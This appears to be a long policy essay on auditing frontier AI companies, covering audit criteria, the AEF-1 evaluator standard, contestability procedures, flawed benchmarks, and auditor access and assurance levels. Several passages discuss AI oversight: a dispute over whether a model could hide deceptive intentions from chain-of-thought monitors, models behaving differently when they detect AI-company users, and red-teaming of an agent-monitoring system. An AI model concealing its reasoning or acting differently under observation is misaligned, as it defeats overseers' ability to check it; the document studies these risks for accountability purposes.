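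Readers can't apply a threshold of "a factor of 2" unless they know what is being measured and which earlier period it is compared with. It could refer to how fast models improve or to how much research staff get done. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. That interval includes values well below and well above two. The result also depends on whether the rule counts the whole speed-up or only AI's share. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed in a doubling, its share would amount to a factor of 1.6. A company that wants outsiders to be able to use such a rule should publish a worked calculation with it, including what happens when the estimate's interval spans the threshold.

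Criteria can also lose their transparency if they change after the results are known. Suppose the threshold is 5% on Monday. On Wednesday the model succeeds once in 60 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 7.7%. On Thursday the company raises the threshold to 10%, and on Friday it releases the model. Anyone can read the rule in force on Friday, and the model meets it. Only a record of the old text, the new text, the dates and the reason for the change would show that the company raised the threshold after the test. The company might have had a good reason, such as a flaw in the simulated networks, so a ban on late changes would be too strict. The auditor could instead report the result under both versions.

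### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the terms of third-party testing, is titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can fill in and publish with their results to show which conditions they met.

The most detailed public criticism of it is *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which examines its clauses on independence and conflicts of interest. In these clauses, the "system provider" is the AI company.

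| Clause | What it covers | Gap that Bak-Coleman finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The system provider did not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the provider's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | No specific question would catch a sister's shares in the company, or a donor who has also invested in it |
| 2.4(3) | Disclosure of any stake that a competitor holds in the evaluator | The evaluator must disclose the stake but can still do the work |
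| 2.4(5) | Whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the provider or its direct competitors | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

The last gap has already had consequences. One member of METR's team for the November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which covers only current work. METR seems to have disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this. He also found that a METR report evaluating OpenAI credited a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR, and that the report's checklist omitted the researcher's former job.

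Academic journals solved this problem long ago by asking about past interests as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman cites the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. AEF-1 could easily add a similar question. A competitor's stake in an assessor is harder to deal with. OpenAI announced the AI research firm Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the assessment. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but they can't tell from it how much to discount.

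Bak-Coleman could make these objections because the Forum published its terms instead of leaving them in private contracts. He could quote a clause, compare it with a journal's policy, and name an evaluation that slipped through.

So far, most adopters of the AEF-1 standard have been evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early use of AEF-1 by Transluce, a non-profit research lab, in an evaluation of how models handle mental health, by METR in a May 2026 report, and by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in its published principles. None of the three is an AI company. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), so the people who wrote the standard overlap with its early users. That is understandable for a new standard,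 but adoption by a developer would be stronger evidence that the terms constrain anyone. NPR also reports that without uniform rules, evaluators face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess.

### What reports should state, and what they do state

Governments have started to publish advice on what an evaluator should record. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to define precisely what a test measures, say why they are running it, and acknowledge what it leaves out. It also wants them to explain why the tasks are relevant to the real world and document what any public benchmark they use is supposed to measure. If they adjust prompts or scoring, they should log each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. When a model grades the answers, they should check its grades against human judgments on a representative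 sample.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), gives similar advice and adds that evaluators should name the risks or opportunities they are testing for and the contexts to which the results apply. It is less clear how much evaluators should reveal about methods that could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that members of the International Network left this question open, along with how flexible report templates should be.

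The Network's guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it and publish a carefully documented score of 7% without saying whether 7% is acceptable. The guidance would improve the evidence in an audit, but someone else would still have to set the criteria.

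Actual reporting falls far short even of this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers to work out what a report should contain, then built software to check about 102,000 published results against that list. The results came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside party reported on the same thing, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation.

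For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the study, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The missing settings make it hard to find out why.

These figures probably overstate the secrecy somewhat. The software works from structured records, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a long report. Most of the data also concern public benchmarks, while a safety audit would often use tests written for the purpose. Still, companies that omit the temperature setting when reporting a mathematics score are probably not much more forthcoming about tests of their safeguards.

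A scoring label can mislead too. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. In the original source, that figure is for one category of problems within a smaller version of the set. They want every score labeled with its full path, from the family of benchmarks down to the metric.

Reuel and colleagues compare their reporting cards with more than a dozen other tools and formats, including *Audit Cards* and STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that companies publish about their models. They judge that STREAM covers only part of what a report needs and omits the records of individual test runs. They also say that most reporting formats remain proposals, and that evaluators have been slow to adopt forms they must fill in by hand. Their own cards therefore draw on existing data and leave every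 field optional. That makes sense for a public database, where a partial record is better than none. In an audit, however, a company could leave an optional field blank to avoid giving an awkward answer, so the fields that can change a verdict should be compulsory.

### Public criteria and private evidence

Brundage and colleagues argue that even complete disclosure can't by itself give people well-calibrated trust in frontier AI. Some of the evidence has to stay confidential, most readers would need an expert to interpret the rest, and public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. They conclude that independent experts have to examine the private material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a similar case for giving evaluators deep access and having them share their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

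This is a good argument for auditors, but it doesn't justify secret criteria. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to break into 1% of networks or 10% of them, and then learns that it passed an audit. If the criterion was no successful break-ins in 59 runs, the safer model would pass about 55% of the time and the more dangerous one about 0.2% of the time, so the reader can be 99.6% confident that this is the safer model. If the criterion was no successful break-ins in ten runs, the two would pass about 90% and 35% of the time, and the reader can be only 72% confident. A reader who thinks the auditor was equally likely to have used either test ends up at about 81%. If the company chose the test, it probably chose the easier one, so the right figure is closer to 72%. Even if the auditor had better access, the reader still wouldn't know which test was used.

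Cotra (2026) takes the objection further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She points out that companies don't make structured, standard safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. The science therefore doesn't yet support "auditing" such things, and safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.

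METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of her argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

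His concern is reasonable, and the redactions would matter less if there were an agreed way to calculate the acceleration. Readers could then treat METR's figure much like an accountant's, as the result of applying a known rule to private records. Without such a rule, readers can rely only on the evidence and the auditor's interpretation of it. The vaguer the criterion, the more evidence a company has to publish before outsiders have good reason to believe the result.

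## How criteria and audit findings can be challenged

Criteria are contestable when outsiders and auditees can challenge them through a procedure that requires someone to answer and can lead to a change. Publishing criteria does not by itself make them contestable, because the people who set them can ignore a reader who writes to point out a mistake.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found "visibility without contestability" in Canada's federal register of AI systems. The paper also distinguishes an institution's duty from a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for AI in government directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it creates no enforceable right, so a person who never gets the notice can't use the framework to demand it. An audit standard could have the same gap if it only required the auditor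 to "consider public comments", because no commenter could enforce that duty. Commenters would have a right if the auditor had to reply within thirty days and an arbitrator could step in when no reply came.

Researchers who study algorithmic decisions distinguish contesting a decision from seeking "recourse". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains that a person seeking recourse treats the decision as correct and wants to know how to get a different one, while a person contesting it thinks it was wrong. A company that fails an audit is seeking recourse if it repairs its safeguards and asks for a new test, and contesting the result if it argues that the auditor miscounted. An audit scheme needs to allow both, because a company that was failed by mistake has nothing to repair.

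### What people can challenge, and who they are

The example criterion, that a model must take control of fewer than 5% of secret test networks, could lead to four kinds of dispute.

| Object of challenge | Example of an objection | What the challenger needs to see | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | 5% is too high | The text and the reasons for it | A new version of the rule |
| Its application | The auditor scored a successful break-in as a failure | The scoring rule and the record of the run | Rescoring or a repeated test |
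| The finding | The auditor concludes that the model "doesn't help attackers", but tested only what it does alone | The evidence and the auditor's reasoning | A corrected conclusion |
| The redaction | The company blacked out the number of runs, which would help no attacker | The kind of information removed and the stated ground | Publication, a summary or a reasoned refusal |

Separating challenges to the criteria from challenges to the findings stops a company from using one to win the other. If a company fails an audit and argues that the 5% limit is too strict, it may persuade the standard-setters to change the limit for later audits, but the auditor still applied the existing rule correctly.

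The audited company should have standing to raise all four. It already holds most of the evidence, so it needs only the draft report and the scoring of its own runs. It shouldn't see the secret networks, but the auditor can let an outside specialist inspect any that the company says are faulty.

Other experts, such as security researchers, should be able to challenge criteria or findings if they can identify a specific error, whether or not it harmed them. To do this, they need the methods and some sample tasks. For errors in secret tasks, they also need to inspect those tasks under supervision.

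Affected people might include the staff and patients of a hospital that criminals attacked with a model's help. They need to know that somebody audited the model, what the audit covered and where to complain. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, asks whether to limit who can contest a decision and what information they would need to do so meaningfully. For frontier AI, requiring proof of personal injury would be a mistake, because nobody could then challenge a weak criterion until after an attack. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI and found that public-interest groups often act for people exposed to harms too diffuse to trace to one victim. Such groups should be able to challenge audit criteria too.

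### Errors in tests that experts made

Outside challenges matter partly because careful experts can still make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, is a useful case because OpenAI had already screened it for errors. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI filtered out the faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second inspection, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in at least 59.4% of these problems. Some tests were so narrow that a working program could fail them. In one problem, the hidden tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked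 for features that the description hadn't asked for. The 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark, since OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, but these flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and then inspected that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little and passed incomplete programs.

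FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians, had similar trouble. In May 2026 its publisher, the research institute Epoch AI, announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. A rule that compares two models might have given the right answer despite these errors, but a rule with a fixed pass mark could have given the wrong one. Only twelve of the 338 remaining problems are public, so most outsiders could not have found the mistakes themselves.

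Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine answers that six physics tests had marked wrong. On the three tests drawn from public sources, the physicists blamed 148 of 152 apparent model errors on the question, the reference answer or the grader. One automated grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. For four of the six tests, however, the physicists looked only at questions that a model had failed on every attempt. Such a review can justify raising a score but hardly ever lowering it.

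Someone other than the developer has to be able to inspect a safety test, because the developer has little motive to look for faults that make its model seem safer. A developer wants high scores in mathematics and programming, so it has good reason to look for faults that lower them. In a test of hacking ability, it wants a low score. If the grader wrongly marks a successful break-in as a failure, the model looks safer, and the developer gains nothing by reporting the error.

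Auditors also make mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a tool for testing whether a question's format affected a model's score. The tool recorded the new format where the program writing the prompts never read it. On two multiple-choice tests, none of the changes reached the prompt, so an auditor could have concluded that format made no difference when nobody had tested it. The paper lists such errors and their repairs so that readers can "audit our audit".

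### A published disagreement about sabotage

In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, though not negligible. By sabotage it meant a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument. METR graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it threatened the conclusion. A draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version had 9 minor and 3 significant issues, with no critical issues in either.

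METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that the model would have to plan any effective deception in the reasoning it writes out before answering, where monitors could catch it. METR thought that training might have taught the model to leave such thoughts out, almost by instinct, especially if the training penalised them. Anthropic had at first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

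METR had limited ability to check other answers. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's official replies, but had completed only one interview when it published. Anthropic could also review METR's text for confidential information before publication, though METR reports that the review changed nothing. The number of issues fell, but readers can't tell how many Anthropic fixed and how many it persuaded METR to drop. They could have learned this from a log of each issue and its outcome.

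In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote that they largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some disagreements. They published without waiting for consensus, which was a good choice because readers could see both positions and exactly where they differed. But the exercise was voluntary, and nobody was responsible for deciding who was right about the hidden reasoning.

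### Procedures for a challenge

A criterion is easiest to challenge before anyone has applied it. The body that writes it can publish a draft, take comments for a fixed period and answer each substantive point with a reason, not just an acknowledgement. For example, it could answer an objection to a 5% threshold by explaining that it kept the figure because attackers in the cases it studied gave up on tools this unreliable. Critics could then check those cases. Members of the body who disagree with the final rule should publish a dissent, so that readers know which parts are doubtful and the next revision can start with them.

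Once the rule is in force, a version history lets people in later disputes check what changed. Epoch AI lists the date and number of its FrontierMath corrections and keeps the first version available. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and listed the differences between its reviews.

During the audit, the company being audited should be able to correct factual errors in the draft report. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to do this without unduly influencing the conclusions. For example, a company could point out that the test network had 40 machines, not 14. If it asks the auditor to describe its monitoring as "developing" instead of "weak", it is asking to change a judgment, and the auditor should refuse unless the company provides new evidence. The auditor can allow one round of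 written corrections and publish a list of those made and refused, with confidential details removed.

If the audited company or an outsider still disputes a finding, a second auditor can review the case. The second auditor should start by rescoring the existing records, which costs little and would catch a misread log. A full repeat costs more and gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If the company may demand a new test after each failure, the chance that a model with a true success rate of 5% passes rises from just under 5% on one test to about 14% over three and 39% over ten. A company should therefore have to show a specific error in the first test before it gets a second, and the auditor should publish both results.

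An arbitrator can settle any remaining disputes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that private bodies offer an internal appeal unit, separate from the people who made the decision, with a further route to an ombud, tribunal or regulator. It also calls for impartial reconsideration by a set deadline. In an audit dispute, the arbitrator might have thirty days to rule on whether the auditor followed the criterion. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) argues that organisations should set up such procedures before any dispute and leave no room for interpretation in them. That is realistic when the question is whether the auditor did 59 runs, but not when the dispute is about what those runs imply, so the arbitrator also needs technical expertise and must give reasons.

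Redaction disputes suit arbitration particularly well, because the person objecting can't see the text. Anthropic asked METR to judge its 2025 redactions by their scope, their stated justification, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was material to any disagreement. METR found them reasonable. It also recommended that Anthropic summarise one redacted passage about how its models differed, and Anthropic added some of those details to the public version. An arbitrator who can read the full text could apply the same four tests when the auditor and the company disagree. If the deadline passes without a ruling, the rest of the report should still be published on time, with the disputed passage redacted and marked as disputed, because the passage can be released later but can't be withdrawn once published.

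Finally, criteria need a review date, since a bad rule may survive only because nobody challenges it. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image input and image generation in less than a year, and argue that any fixed standard soon falls behind. They want a standing board to keep revising standards, with continuing involvement from the people affected. A yearly review would be a sensible minimum for the network test, with an earlier one if attacks become much cheaper.

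### A dispute over the 5% threshold

Suppose a group of hospital security staff thinks the 5% threshold is too lax. They are challenging the criterion, so they don't need to show that any audit was wrong. On day 1 they file a two-page objection proposing a threshold of 1%. They argue that an attempt costs about $20, so a criminal can afford fifty. At a 5% success rate, fifty independent attempts would give the criminal about a 92% chance of getting in.

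The standard-setting body has ten days to decide whether the objection is specific enough to answer. It clearly is, so the body publishes it and invites replies until day 40. A developer responds that attempts on the same network aren't independent, since a model that fails once will usually fail again for the same reason. The developer adds that a 1% threshold would require 299 clean runs instead of the current 59.

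Both sides have a point, and the body can see that the proposed remedy doesn't fit the complaint. The dispute depends on whether attempts are independent, which neither side has measured. If they are, a 1% success rate per attempt gives the criminal about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty tries. If the outcome depends only on the network, extra tries add nothing, and the group's argument gives no reason to change the threshold.

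The body asks a second auditor to measure the effect of repeated attempts by day 75. The auditor takes an older model that succeeds in 4% of single attempts and gives it fifty attempts at each of 100 retired test networks. The model should break into about 87 networks if the attempts are independent, and about four if repeats add nothing. If it breaks into 31, the group overestimated the effect of repetition, but the developer was wrong to treat it as minor.

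On day 90 the body keeps the 5% figure but changes what it measures. The model now gets up to fifty attempts at each network, and the auditor must show with 95% confidence that the model takes control of fewer than 5% of the networks. The model must still fail on all 59 networks tested, but this now takes up to 2,950 attempts, which raises their cost from about $1,200 to as much as $59,000. The body publishes its reasons, the test results and both versions of the rule. Models that passed under the old version keep that result, labelled with the version used, and must take the new test within six months.

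One member dissents because the new rule doesn't deal with criminals who don't care which hospital they rob. Such a criminal can try fifty different hospitals once each, so the original 92% calculation is roughly right in that case. The body replies that the criterion is about attacks on a chosen target, and puts the dissent on the agenda for next year's review. The hospital group gets a stricter test, though not the one it asked for, and can use the dissenter's argument in its next challenge.

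### Delay, money and attrition

A hostile dispute could easily continue after the model it concerns has been replaced, because even friendly review takes time. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report ran from 20 August to 28 October, and the final report contained only limited discussion of models released in the meantime.

The delay does less harm if a challenge doesn't suspend anything by itself. A criterion should stay in force until the body replaces it, and a finding should stand, marked as disputed, until somebody overturns it. Epoch AI did roughly this when it posted its warning in May 2026 and released a corrected version a month later. If challenges suspended results automatically, a failing company would always file one to lift the consequences, and a competitor could hold up a rival's release by challenging its pass. An arbitrator should be able to suspend a result early,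 but only on evidence of a serious error and serious danger. This rule is hard on a company that an auditor has wrongly failed, which is a good reason to correct plain counting errors within days.

Money is a harder problem to solve. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the barriers to challenging algorithmic decisions in court. They also describe a survey of social media users in which many of the 230 people who appealed against a platform's decision had difficulties, such as getting no instructions or no reply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates a right to contest as "strained" when formal channels exist but people lack the information or resources to use them. A hospital group may have only a few volunteers to challenge an AI company that has lawyers, statisticians and the complete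 test records.

Cheaper tools help a little. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that using five AI models together to check 50 complex test tasks for errors cost under $15, although experts still had to review what the models flagged. But challengers can't use such tools on tasks they aren't allowed to see. Letting challengers file an argument and having the standard-setting body pay for the experiment would help more, as in the hospital case, where the group needed only some arithmetic and the second auditor ran the 5,000 attempts. A levy on audited companies could fund this, though a company will still know more about its own model than anyone who challenges it.

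Companies can also wear down an auditor or critic by never letting a dispute end. Pi and colleagues found that institutions responded to challenges by denying harm, restricting who could contest, avoiding scrutiny, and making tactical concessions or delaying. When challenges succeeded, the gains were often partial or reversible. Because Pi and colleagues chose prominent and well-documented cases, their study can't show how common each tactic is, but an auditee could use most of them. For example, it might object to forty findings, lose on thirty-five, and then raise those thirty-five objections again in new wording. An auditor who is about to start another job will be tempted to concede a few.

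The limits already described (one round of corrections, a published log and no repeat without a specific error) make this harder. The arbitrator could also refuse to reopen a settled point without new evidence, and charge auditees for the time spent on groundless objections. Small outside groups should be exempt, since the threat of a charge might silence them. Criteria should stay open to challenge indefinitely. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts had checked each problem, but didn't report how many faults the experts had missed until February 2026.

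## What access auditors need and how it can be given

Suppose the network-attack criterion requires auditors to test a model with its safeguards off, but the company gives its auditor only an account on the public chatbot. Without safeguards, the model takes control of 40% of test networks. A filter on the chatbot blocks 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so the auditor sees a success rate of 0.4%, and the model has about a 79% chance of failing in all 59 test runs. The auditor would probably pass the model, even though a thief who copied its weights could run it without the filter and break into 40% of networks.

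How well auditors can apply criteria depends on their access, including whether they can choose which company records to examine. Suppose a criterion forbids agents from reaching outside systems during tests, and agents did so in 100 of last year's 10,000 test runs. An auditor who draws 300 logs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If the company picks the 300 logs, the auditor might find none, however carefully they read.

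### What each kind of access can verify

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides model access into black-box, grey-box and white-box access. An auditor of a whole company also needs organisational access, meaning access to its documents, logs, computing records and staff.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can check | A claim it cannot check |
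|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends prompts and reads the outputs | "The chatbot refuses these 200 dangerous requests" | "The model doesn't know the answers" |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | "The model is nowhere near answering this request" | "Nobody could retrain the model to answer" |
| White-box | Sees all the internals and can retrain the model | "A week of retraining by experts didn't make the model answer" | "Our engineers use this same version" |
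| Organisational | Reads records and talks to staff | "A second engineer reviewed the network rules before every test" | "The model couldn't get past those rules" |

Outside testers usually get black-box access. Some can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. A company can make black-box tests more informative by supplying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. But testers still learn only from the answers the model gives during the tests.

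Grey-box access helps testers detect rare dangerous answers. Suppose a model starts to answer a dangerous request, instead of refusing, once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sends the request 100 times has less than a 10% chance of seeing this. With access to the model's probabilities, the tester could see immediately that the model has a 0.1% chance of producing the first word of an answer. An attacker who can send the request 2,000 times has about an 86% chance of getting the model to start answering at least once.

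White-box access lets auditors do what someone who stole the model's weights could do. They can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) to see whether a dangerous ability returns, because safety training may have taught the model to refuse without removing the ability. They can also study its activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it works. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which testers who could use these internals attacked models more effectively than testers who could only send prompts.

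Auditors need access to a company's internal data and systems to check claims about the company, even if they have complete access to its model. To review Anthropic's February 2026 claims about AI speeding up its research, METR needed internal monitoring data and a survey of how staff used AI models. In another project, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that this exposed several new vulnerabilities. Prompting the public chatbot would probably not have revealed them.

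Auditors can use computing records to find what a company left out of its disclosures. Suppose a company has 10,000 AI chips and gives the auditor a list of the models it trained over 90 days. The chips could supply 900,000 chip-days of work, but the listed training runs, customer traffic and repairs account for only 700,000. The auditor can ask what happened to the other 200,000. The answer may be harmless, such as idle chips or failed experiments, but it could also be a model that isn't on the list.

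Auditors also need people who can explain the records. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents gets no more done than one given none. An engineer can tell an auditor in five minutes which dashboard the staff ignore. Interviews are weaker evidence than records because people forget things and protect their employers, so auditors should use them mainly to find out which records to request.

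Deeper access can also distort what auditors see. Krywko describes research by Transluce, the non-profit lab mentioned earlier, that gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user appeared to work for an AI company, models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. The effects were small on average, but an auditor with a company login might see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behaviour without signalling that a test is under way. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling everyday use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors could use real logs to check how a model normally behaves and designed tests to look for new problems.

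### Levels of assurance and levels of access

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. For example, if a company says its engineers use four models internally when they actually use five, an auditor who relies only on the company's word would miss the fifth.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They might test one of the four models thoroughly and report that it met the criterion, without learning about the fifth. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.

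At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company. The auditors might learn of the fifth model by asking a dozen engineers which models they use. They could still miss it if the company had coached its engineers and removed references to that model from its records. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

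At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted and might check the list of models against raw computing records. At AAL-4, they can rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusion. That would require evidence the company couldn't have forged, perhaps continuous readings from measuring devices that the auditors control. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither level was technically or organisationally feasible yet. They proposed a research programme and early pilots with the leading companies, starting with AAL-3.

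Since then, some audits have moved towards AAL-2. METR now has deep access at Anthropic and relies less on what the company chooses to tell it, although its work covers particular risks rather than the whole company. None of the arrangements companies announced in October and November would let an auditor rule out deliberate deception.

Charnock and colleagues propose a separate scale with a confusingly similar name, access levels (ALs). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but doesn't define the term, so the researchers define three levels and match them to phrases in the code.

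| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A model with significantly greater capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step-change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

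The information includes details of the training data, the company's own test results and how its safeguards work. Charnock and colleagues also consider how much time testers get. Some testers get no access before release, while others get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, testers can repair a faulty test and run it again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there.

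Someone has to choose the access level before the tests begin, but the suggested uses for each level depend partly on what the tests are meant to find out. A company that wrongly believes its new model poses little risk will offer AL1, the level least likely to reveal the mistake. A safer rule would be to start at AL2 and allow AL1 only for small changes to a model that has already been through a deeper test.

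The two scales also measure different things, so a report should give both the access and the assurance level. An auditor could have AL3 access to one model, with permission to retrain it for a month, and still know nothing about the fifth model in the earlier example. The audit would be very good evidence about that one model but weak evidence about the company.

### The open letter on embedded evaluators

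In September 2026, when several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their offices, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

In the letter, the AI Evaluator Forum first asks for evaluators who are independent of the company and have full editorial control. Second, it asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Third, it asks for openness about methods, findings and the terms of access, including a direct line to the company's board and redactions only on a short list of grounds. Fourth, it asks that evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of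 funding.

The fifth condition in the letter has the greatest effect on what auditors can verify. Under it, evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, specifically the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. That includes the same systems, data, tools and rooms, and private conversations with relevant staff. The condition excludes sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

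Outsiders can check whether auditors have the same access as the company's own risk assessors. An evaluator can ask what the company's head of risk assessment can open and list every difference from their own access. "Deep access" is too vague to check this way, and "employee-level access" isn't much better, because a new salesperson is also an employee. However, a company that withholds information from its own risk assessors could also withhold it from auditors and still meet the standard. Auditors therefore also need a right to request material that the company's risk assessors have never seen.

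Embedding auditors in a company makes them less independent, and access rules can't prevent this. Chiodo worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them, and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An audit team could reduce this risk by rotating its embedded members and having colleagues outside the company review their conclusions.

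### What companies have given in practice

Before 2026, outside access mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Those tests could find dangerous abilities, but outsiders learned little from them about what a company did with its models internally.

For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR examined the risk that agents would deliberately cause harm inside a company. This was an important step because one evaluator put similar questions to four competitors. METR wrote a private report for each company, and readers could see only the non-public evidence that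 the companies approved for release.

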